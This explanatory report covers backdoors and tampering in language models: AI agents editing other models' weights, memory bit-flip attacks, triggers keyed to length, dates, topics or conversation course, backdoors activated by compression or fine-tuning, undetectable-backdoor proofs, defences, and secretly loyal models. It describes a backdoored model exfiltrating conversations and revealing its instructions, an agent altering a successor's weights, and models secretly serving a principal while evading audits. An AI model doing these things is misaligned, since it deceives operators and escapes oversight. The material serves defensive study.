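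Repeated sessions with a different set-up gave the attacker much better results. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek Flash model edit three open language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, using film reviews in some sessions and business reviews in others. Over 18 sessions, the attack success rate averaged 99.2%, and 97.6% on the kind of review not used in the session. The edited models' general ability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. In 17 of the sessions, the DeepSeek model ended up changing the final layer, the same place that Lazarus uses. A session cost $1.74 on average.

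In the study by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's model had failed to edit a smaller language model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, instructions and working conditions differed, but they show that one failed edit is weak evidence that a model can't edit weights. The practical concern for developers is that an AI agent that is good at editing weights and has write access to checkpoints could alter its successor without touching the training. So far, researchers have shown AI agents editing weights successfully only in models far smaller than a frontier model.

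### Faults in memory

An attacker can sometimes change weights without permission to write to them. While a model is running, its weights are held in memory as bits, each stored as a small electrical charge. A technique called Rowhammer accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks in neighbouring rows and bits there flip from 0 to 1 or back. A program that shares hardware with a model could in principle damage the model this way, even though the operating system keeps the two apart.

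The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by less than 1%. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about $3.4\times10^{36}$, which can ruin everything the model calculates afterwards. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because a single flip can move a weight by no more than about half the range of values it can take. Most random flips are therefore either harmless or destructive. An attacker who wants to plant a particular behaviour has to choose which bits to flip, so he needs a copy of the weights and must know where they are in memory.

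Early work on such attacks used image classifiers. Hong and colleagues cite a method by Rakin and colleagues that searches for a small number of weights that an attacker can change to create a backdoor. In 2024 Coalson and colleagues reported that fewer than 25 well-chosen bit flips could make language models with billions of weights comply with harmful requests. The following year, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in an Nvidia graphics card's memory and severely reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. These results don't demonstrate an attack on a frontier model in a data centre, where error-correcting memory repairs most single flips and an outsider would struggle to run a program on the right machine.

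### What each change leaves behind

| Change | Weights that differ from the original | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with another model | Practically all | A large file transfer; different answers to many ordinary prompts |
| Replacement with an earlier checkpoint | Most or all | An exact match with an older file, if the developer kept it |
| Brief retraining | Nearly all, mostly by small amounts | Use of graphics chips; training examples and logs |
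| Rank-one edit | Up to every entry in one or a few tables, all in one simple pattern | A write to the file |
| Edited neurons | A tiny fraction, often by large amounts | A write to the file |
| Memory fault | One or a few, only in the running copy | Perhaps a memory error report; reloading the file removes it |

Astra's edits to versions of the news sorter, a language model, changed 0.02% to 0.11% of the weights, whereas fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 97% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning on clean data could change more than 99.99%. The number of changed weights can therefore distinguish a small edit from retraining, but not malicious retraining from honest retraining.

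Edited neurons can look unusual even to someone who has no original, and Zeng and colleagues built a detector that catches most Lazarus edits this way, but reliable detection requires the original, according to Help Net Security. The pessimism of Hong and colleagues applies to somebody who receives a network and has nothing to compare it with. She has to work out what the weights do, and any of billions of numbers could be part of a backdoor. With a trusted original $\theta_0$, she can instead calculate

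$$\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$$

If the deployed model should be an exact copy, every entry of $\Delta$ must be zero. The developer can then detect a single altered weight among a trillion without understanding what it does. For exact copies, a recorded hash serves the same purpose and takes up much less space. Checking the file would not detect a fault in memory, so the developer would also have to check the running copy.

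The comparison is harder when the developer has made legitimate changes to the model in between. Microsoft's advice, as ITPro reports it, relies on the fact that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few vectors. Suppose fine-tuning moves each neuron's vectors by 1% of their length, and an attacker replaces seven of them with unrelated vectors of the same length. Those seven would move by about 140%, which is easy to spot. An attacker who expects this check could use poisoned fine-tuning instead, or try to spread the edit over more neurons. Kirkwood similarly objects that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it.

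Converting the weights to less precise numbers also changes nearly all of them, and some backdoors become active only after this conversion. If the conversion is exactly repeatable, the developer can convert the trusted original again on a separate machine and compare the two results bit by bit.

All of this depends on having a copy of the model from before the tampering, stored where the attacker cannot reach it. A developer can save one as soon as training ends. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub often has no such copy, which is why Zeng and colleagues want vendors to declare the base model and every later modification. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base would still miss a backdoor from the base model's pretraining, because both would contain it.

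## Why ordinary tests miss a triggered flaw

Users who have no trusted original for comparison usually judge a model by its answers. Benchmarks score the model on a fixed set of questions, and safety tests check whether it refuses harmful requests. Both cover a tiny part of what users might ask, so a backdoor hardly affects the results if neither includes its trigger.

### How one model learns two behaviours

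To plant a backdoor through training, an attacker needs ordinary examples as well as triggered ones. A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why. Let the probability of the payload be

$$P(\text{payload})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+cs)}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The number $b$ is the general tendency to produce the payload, and $c$ is the extra effect of the trigger. Suppose both start at zero and the attacker trains only on triggered examples. Each step then raises $b$ and $c$ by the same amount, because they have the same effect on those examples. By the time the payload appears on 99% of triggered inputs, $b$ has reached 2.3, and the payload also appears on 91% of ordinary inputs. Ordinary examples correct this. They push $b$ down and leave $c$ alone, since $cs$ is zero for them. Training on both kinds can reach $b=-4.6$ and $c=9.2$, which gives the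 payload 99% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it.

A language model has to work out $s$ from the text, and it may instead learn a rough substitute, such as the general subject of the poisoned examples. Attackers can prevent this by including near misses in the training data. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with a harmful request only if a certain word had occurred in the model's own previous answer. For each example with the word, they added a matching one without it, in which the model refused.

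Some triggers are easy to learn because the model already keeps track of them. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as a trigger. Language models encode the position of every token because word order affects meaning. The researchers could read the input length from the early layers of both a clean and a backdoored model. This information weakened towards the last layers of the clean model, but the backdoored model preserved it. The poisoned examples seem to have taught the model to use information that it would otherwise have partly discarded.

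The ordinary examples also preserve the model's performance on ordinary tasks. A clean version of Google's Gemma-3-4B sorted news articles by subject with 91.7% accuracy, and a version with a length trigger reached 91.0%. The loss was larger on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at about 5.6 percentage points. A customer could easily miss even that loss, because she has no clean version of the same model to compare it with.

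### How many tests it would take

If the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of the prompts that testers use, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$$

If $q$, the chance that a prompt contains the trigger, is one in ten million, a million tests have only a 9.5% chance of including the trigger at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million tests. A service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

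The testers also have to notice the payload when it appears. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the trigger occurs in ten of them. Even if the model gets all ten wrong, its score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A score of 90% on that many questions has a standard error of 0.3 points, so testers couldn't distinguish the drop from ordinary variation.

The formula assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from everything users might ask, which is rarely true. A benchmark of school mathematics contains no operating-system code, however many questions it has. If a backdoor is triggered by such code, $q$ is zero on the benchmark and close to one for a developer who works on the operating system. Adding a new kind of task to the tests can therefore help more than adding a million more questions of the old kind.

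A payload can also be a small change in how often something happens. If a model normally writes insecure code in a share $p_1$ of cases and the trigger raises this to $p_2$, the number of samples needed in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rate of 11% from one of 10% takes about 14,700 samples with the trigger and as many without it, while telling 30% from 20% takes about 290 of each.

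These numbers apply to a tester who knows which prompts to put in which group. If she doesn't, the triggered prompts are mixed in with the rest. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 11% for one subject, which makes up 1% of her test prompts. The overall rate rises from 10% to 10.01%, and she would need about 141 million samples from the suspect model, and as many from a clean one, to detect this change.

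### Phrases, styles, topics and dates

A fixed phrase gives the attacker the most control over $q$. There are about 141 trillion sequences of ten lower-case letters, so no tester will enter a particular one by chance. Most of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested never appeared without their trigger. But a meaningless string looks odd in a prompt, and the attacker needs a way to get it there. An ordinary word or name doesn't stand out, and users will type it themselves, but testers may type it too.

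The trigger can also be a property of the whole text. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, repeated three older attacks of this kind on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 triggered examples each. The trigger was meant to make the models output a fixed hostile sentence.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
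| A certain sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| A certain writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A telltale mixture of words | 89% | 9% |

Researchers call these attacks stealthy because a reader would probably see nothing suspicious in such prompts, but behavioural tests can easily expose them. At a false trigger rate of 9%, 50 ordinary prompts have a 99% chance of producing the hostile sentence at least once. These false triggers occur because ordinary writing can partly resemble the trigger style, so the model cannot distinguish the two as cleanly as it can recognise a fixed phrase.

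An attacker can make a trigger rarer by requiring several cues together. If two unrelated cues each occur in one prompt in a thousand, both occur in one in a million. Kaneko trained models to respond only when every string in a set of up to ten was present, using counterexamples that contained some of the strings but not all. The models needed more training examples as the number of strings grew. Wen and colleagues combined two different kinds of cue, a text marker and a minimum length, and the model tended to rely on the marker and neglect the length. They had to add extra examples close to the length limit to correct this.

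A topic or type of task can also be the trigger, as in AISLE's demonstration with Linux kernel files. A company that tested such a model only on web development would miss the flaw, even though a kernel developer would get the payload every time.

A model can react to a topic in this way without anyone having planned it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though they were irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect could be an unintended result of training the model to follow official political positions, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor. The customer would get the same insecure code either way, and a behavioural test cannot show whether anyone intended it. An ordinary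 coding benchmark would miss the effect because its tasks don't mention Tibet. A tester who thinks to compare prompts with and without the topic could detect it with a manageable number of samples.

A date is a convenient trigger for an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay inactive throughout testing. A language model has no clock, so it has to find the date in the text it reads or infer it from events mentioned there. Developers often put the current date in a model's standing instructions, which could switch the backdoor on for all users on the same day. Before that day, every test that uses the real date misses the backdoor. Testers can enter false dates, but they have to try one that activates it. Bowen and colleagues found that most of the OpenAI models they poisoned did not learn such a trigger well. The *Terminator* experiment showed that a model can infer a date trigger that none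 of its training examples contained.

### The course and length of a conversation

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor activated only after the model itself had produced a particular word. The attacker first asks a harmless question whose answer is likely to contain the word, then makes the harmful request in the next turn. Neither message contains the trigger, so a filter that inspects only what users type cannot detect it. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 50 of which contained both the word and a harmful answer.

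| Model | Word appeared in first answer | Then complied with the harmful request | Both | MT-Bench score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 60% | 94% | 56% | 5.20, 5.28 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 51% | 100% | 51% | 4.96, 4.86 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 22% | 100% | 22% | 4.51, 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 84% | 31% | 6.76, 6.71 |

The near-perfect success rates that the paper emphasises count only conversations in which the word had appeared. Across all attempts, the attack worked between a fifth and just over half of the time, though an attacker can try again. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by another model, barely changed. With twice as many poisoned examples, three of the scores fell by about 0.4, but with four times as many, all three were higher again, so part of the change is probably noise.

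The trigger word occurred in 0.02% to 0.19% of the turns in three public collections of conversations, so a test with 1,000 turns would include it about twice at most. Even then, the payload also required a harmful request later in the same conversation. A safety test that puts every harmful request in a new conversation never creates this combination. When the first turn was ordinary, the backdoored models refused 98% to 100% of the harmful requests, so they would have looked safe.

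A length trigger doesn't require any particular word. Wen and colleagues tried three versions, with the backdoor active above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. In all three, two of their models gave the attacker's answer every time the condition held. Gemma-3-4B did so 96.9% of the time at the exact length and 99.5% above the minimum. The attacker's answer was one of four news categories, and a clean model chose it for 25% of the same inputs, so the baseline is 25%. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91.4%.

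To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers also took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the minimum of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, but tripling the distance between neighbouring tokens set off the backdoor every time. The model was evidently responding to how far apart the tokens were, and a longer text contains tokens that are further apart.

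A trigger based on conversation length allows an attack on a user who does nothing unusual, because the model starts to misbehave once the conversation passes a set length. As a proof of concept, the researchers trained a model to e-mail the conversation to an outside address at that point. In another experiment, they trained a model to reveal its standing instructions above a certain length. They used only ten sets of instructions in training, but the model also revealed instructions that were not in the training data.

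Many ordinary prompts would meet a minimum length, however. Ninety tokens is only a short paragraph, so any benchmark with longer questions would set off the trigger constantly. The accuracy figures for the backdoored models cover only inputs that did not meet the length condition. To escape testing, the attacker would have to set the minimum above the length of typical test prompts but below that of long conversations. A single exact length is rarer but less reliable. After the researchers added 100 ordinary examples of the trigger length to the training data, the success rate at the exact length fell to 78%, compared with 95% for a minimum length. Inputs one token too long or too short also sometimes set off the backdoor, which helps a defender search for the trigger.

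### Backdoors that later processing switches on

In some attacks the finished model is harmless until somebody processes it further. Compression can trigger the harm because it rounds different weights to the same value. If the compressed model stores only tenths, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore have the same compressed version, which may behave differently from them. An attacker can look for a harmless model whose compressed version is harmful, as Egashira and colleagues did with language models in 2024. Users who run the compressed version then learn little about it from tests on the full-precision model.

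Customisation can play the same role. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks image classifiers that customers adapt by prompt learning. The customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small pattern, such as a border of pixels, to add to every image. The backdoor activates only when an image contains both this pattern and the attacker's trigger. The attacker creates the backdoor by repeatedly imitating the customer's adaptation and adjusting the model so that the trigger works in the adapted version.

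Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as in a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen nothing wrong at that stage. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack on one model succeeded 98.66% of the time. Two of the six defences tried, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all the poisoned models as clean.

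The attacker still has to know something about the customer. Help Net Security adds that the attack works only if the customer uses prompt learning and matches the model's categories to her own in the way the supplier recommends. When the attacker's practice images differed too much from the customer's, one adapted model became almost useless for its real task, a failure the customer would have noticed. Nobody has reported such an attack on a deployed system.

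Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, removed some of these restrictions. They worked with CLIP, a model that links images and text, and simulated a customer's fine-tuning on a public image collection. They then looked for starting weights $\theta$ that behave like the clean model's but become backdoored after a typical fine-tuning $U$:

$$f_{\theta}\approx f_{\text{clean}},\qquad f_{U(\theta)}\ \text{contains the backdoor}$$

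On five image collections that the attacker had not used, the trigger worked between 0.1% and 0.6% of the time before fine-tuning and at least 99.2% of the time afterwards. The rate after fine-tuning stayed above 94% when the researchers changed the fine-tuning method, the learning rate or the size of the model. The simulation was essential because, without it, the trigger already worked 85% of the time in the model as delivered.

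The poisoned model also passed seven backdoor detectors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor not yet being active, which is a good reason to repeat the checks after fine-tuning. Both customisation attacks concern image models. Fine-tuning a large language model can involve far more data and several different stages, which would be harder for an attacker to simulate. Whatever the model, a developer should test the version that users will run, after all compression and adaptation.

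### Proofs that some backdoors escape every test

More varied prompts or a better detector might expose the flaws described so far, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method. In their main example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few digits of the application so that the classifier approves it.

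Their definition compares an honestly trained classifier $h$ with a backdoored one $\tilde h$. Let $A$ be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every $A$ that runs in a feasible time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

"Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version the tester can also see every weight.

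The first construction works with any classifier and is undetectable in the black-box sense. The firm adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, a number that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction makes $q$ extremely small. If a random input had a $2^{-128}$ chance of containing a valid signature, a trillion tests would find one with a probability of about $3\times10^{-27}$.

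Someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component, because the proof does not guarantee that it is hidden, but she still could not find an input that triggers it. Seeing other people's manipulated applications would not help her, since each signature is valid only for its own message.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data, but only in a special type of network. A random Fourier feature classifier computes

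$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The firm draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest firm does the same, but hides a pattern in the supposedly random numbers. Adding a secret vector to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. A tester could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

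Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar white-box construction for a network with one layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Both proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training. The theorem therefore rules out a test guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network, but it doesn't show that the backdoors somebody could plant in a language model are undetectable.

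### When defence is possible

A defender may be able to examine each input as it arrives and decide whether to trust the answer, without having to decide whether the model contains a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this approach as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker supplies a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

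The random draw matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger first could design both functions so that neither looked more normal than the other, and the defender could only guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so assuming a random draw favours the defender.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

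where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible the class is. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. For a network with billions of weights, $d$ can be in the billions as well. Then $d\varepsilon$ is over 100, and the formula promises nothing better than a coin toss.

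In the defence behind this result, the defender fits a new function to a small random sample of the suspect model's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A small sample is unlikely to contain any of the altered answers, so the new function usually lacks the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the model's answer.

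This generally takes far too long, but it becomes practical for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Some classes have a faster defence. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must be at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender only needs to count the questions.

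Christiano and colleagues also showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a logical circuit so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The attacker does this by obfuscating the circuit, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. However, a language model produced by normal training is not an obfuscated circuit, and the theorem leaves open how well it can be defended.

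It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

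$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

with three calls to $P$. All three are correct about 61% of the time. That is worse than the original program, but the errors now depend on $u$ and no longer on $x$ and $y$. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 random values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to 1% or less. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never has to ask for that sum directly.

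An older defence, which the 2022 paper also analyses, adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. It fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that input. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this by querying the model on inputs spread over the entire range. But to combine the answers, the defender has to know how the correct answers to different inputs are related. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers approximate a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions. Nobody knows a comparable rule for language that would let a defender work out the right reply to one request from the replies to random others.

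The cryptographic constructions require an attacker who controls more than the data. Kaneko proves that poisoned examples alone cannot produce a backdoor of this kind if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels (the answers attached to the examples). If training on the attacker's labelled examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain the same ability. So if a condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

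Experiments on the same four language models supported this. In the easy case, the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models learned it with attack success rates of 81% to 92%, and a defender with the same amount of data could recognise triggered lists with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new lists, and the defender also did no better than chance.

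An attacker who writes weights directly can get around this result. Kaneko cites work from 2024 in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. Therefore, an insider with access to checkpoints or a company that publishes a doctored model is a more plausible source of a cryptographic backdoor than someone who plants text on the web.

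The proof about poisoned data also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. Defenders seldom have them. If one prompt in ten million contained the trigger, a defender would have to collect about 100 billion ordinary prompts to obtain 10,000 triggered ones.

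## Slanted answers and hidden loyalties that need no trigger

Some alterations affect a model's ordinary answers, so a tester can see them without finding a rare trigger. A model with a general slant favours one side on almost any question where the sides differ. A narrow slant appears only on certain subjects, such as one politician or company, and the subject then works as a kind of trigger. An attacker can also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to pursue somebody's interests as a goal. The model then works out what would help in each situation.

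### Is a general slant easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne call broad political bias "straightforward to detect", because evaluators only have to question the model repeatedly on sensitive subjects. The arithmetic mostly supports them. Suppose a clean model favours a certain government in 50% of its answers and a tampered one does so in 60%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for insecure code, a tester needs about 380 answers from each model to detect the difference. If the tampered model favours the government in only 51% of its answers, the tester needs about 39,000 from each, which is still practical when software asks the questions and scores the answers.

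A tester can expose a triggered flaw by comparing the same model's answers with and without the trigger, but a slant that appears everywhere leaves her no clean answers from that model. She could compare it with an earlier version that she trusts, although an honest update may also move the answers by a percentage point or two. Shifts of that size still matter. If a model answers 10 million questions a day on a contested subject, a shift of one percentage point changes 100,000 answers a day.

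Without a trusted version, the tester needs a standard of neutrality. She could ask the same question about two governments and check whether the model treats them alike. But if one government has jailed more journalists than the other, equal criticism of both is not neutral. Banerjee and Aarne concede that every assessment of bias involves some subjective judgement and that official assessments could easily become political.

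Banerjee and Aarne also say that existing benchmarks, including one from OpenAI and one from the US State Department on Chinese Communist Party narratives, reliably identify systematic bias. Such a benchmark can show that a model is biased by the standard of the benchmark's makers, but not that anyone tampered with the model, since the public web has slants of its own. Developers would also struggle to remove the slant, because it is very hard to trace to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and preference training may suppress only its most obvious forms. So Banerjee and Aarne's claim holds for a large slant that most people would recognise, but much less well for a small or disputed one.

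### Slants on particular subjects

Das and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, a positive or negative slant on abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. In three of their five methods, the subject alone brought out the slant, while the other two also required certain words in the prompt. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The table shows the scores for negative slants, averaged over the three subjects.

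| Method | What sets off the slant | 5% of training data poisoned | All of it poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4's slanted answers | Subject | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning on Llama's own slanted answers | Subject | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Subject | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Several trigger words together | Subject and words | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Trigger words with altered internal representations | Subject and words | 0.22 | 0.22 |

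The effect depended heavily on which model wrote the slanted answers. With GPT-4's answers, poisoning 5% of the training set worked as well as poisoning all of it, and the score rose to 0.53 when each poisoned example contained a normal answer followed by the slanted one. Llama's own answers had almost no effect until they made up the whole training set. General ability, measured by the MMLU knowledge test, usually stayed within five points of the original 46%. The most negative model in the table's data, a preference-trained one that scored 0.61 on Biden, fell to 21% on MMLU. That is about what guessing would give, so the damage would have been obvious.

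The positive slants had little measured effect. The most effective one lowered the score from 0.13 to 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the original model was already friendly and that positive answers are harder to learn. They found that the model did assign lower probability to the positive training texts than to the negative ones. But their instructions to the judge defined zero as no negativity, so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one could get the same score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that favourable slants are hard to plant.

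They also tried two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more evenly from layer to layer. It weakened many of the slants, but the one learned from GPT-4's answers stayed strong, and the treated models did substantially worse on MMLU. Some models with a positive slant ended up more negative than the original. CleanGen runs a second, clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. It brought the scores closer to normal without lowering ability, but it needs enough memory for two models. The experiment used the original Llama as the clean model, an ideal reference that a customer rarely has.

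With either defence, a customer still doesn't know which subject to worry about. A tester who thought to ask about Biden would have quickly noticed a rise from 0.13 to 0.45. If she has to search 10,000 subjects for a ten-point shift, she needs 3.8 million answers from each of two models. With a false alarm rate of 5%, she would also wrongly flag about 500 subjects. She can set a stricter threshold and retest the suspicious subjects, but the slant might concern a subject not on her list, such as a single product or a local election.

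### Propaganda sites and the Pravda network

An attacker who cannot reach a developer's fine-tuning data could try to slant a model through the public web. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now better known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites later investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The investigators inferred from the network's behaviour that its main purpose was to get into training data rather than to attract readers, a tactic they named "LLM grooming".

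The 3.6 million Pravda articles are a small amount of pretraining data. At 500 tokens each, they contain 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token dataset. If filters removed 93% of them, as they did with ordinary pages in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, about 0.001% would remain. Poison at that share shifted the preferences of the small models in the experiment by 3 to 11 points, but all of it favoured one company. The Pravda articles cover many subjects, and a crawler may never have collected most of them. They could therefore have affected training, but their number is not enough to establish that they did.

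The best-known evidence of an effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In 2025 it audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses. NewsGuard tested them on claims the network was known to have spread, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers are affected. The result also depends on how obscure the claims are. If hardly anyone except the network has written about a supposed event, a chatbot that searches the web will find little besides the network's articles.

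Such a chatbot may repeat a false claim because it has just read it, even if its weights contain no trace of the network. The operator can then fix this the same day by blocking the sites from search. If the claim came from training, blocking the sites does not remove it, and every copy of the weights has the same flaw. To tell the two apart, a tester can repeat the questions with search switched off, or use a model whose training data ended before the network published the claim. If the false answers disappear, search was probably responsible. Even a high count of false answers from chatbots with search cannot show that anyone has poisoned a model.

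TildeOpen's developers removed the network's domains from their training data and believed they were the first to filter out state propaganda this way. Filtering by domain is simple, but it misses copies of the articles on other sites and doesn't affect what a finished chatbot finds through search.

### The argument for secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. The definition excludes models that favour someone openly and models that have gone wrong by accident.

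In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the conference paper, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is correct, Grok had no secret loyalty, because the definition requires intent, but a user would have received the same answers either way.

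The argument that secret loyalties are a serious danger depends on three claims, one of which is that a capable model could pursue an aim without a trigger. Models already carry out broad instructions that leave the steps to them, and a loyalty would put such an instruction in the weights. But according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model would also need an idea of who the principal is and what he wants, and the ability to recognise an opportunity and judge whether acting on it is worth the risk of discovery.

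Another claim is that an insider could train a secret loyalty into the model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes company leaders and nation states as the most worrying attackers because they can get the necessary access. According to the essay, an attacker would probably leave the technical work to an AI system that does research inside the company, and so would wait until such systems are good enough.

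Audits might miss the loyalty. A model that uses its own judgement has no fixed trigger for an auditor to reconstruct, and it might behave well in every test and act only when the stakes are high. If the model also helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on without further work by the attacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that secretly loyal systems could eventually help someone seize power.

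### Training a model to favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested part of this argument on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views, even violently, if this would benefit a certain politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty therefore had a condition, though a much looser one than a fixed phrase, and the harmful advice could take many forms.

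The training set had about 60,000 artificial conversations. The model encouraged the user in some and refused in others, either because the user's views were not extreme or because the politician was someone else. On new conversations written by a different model, all three model sizes showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to elicit it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

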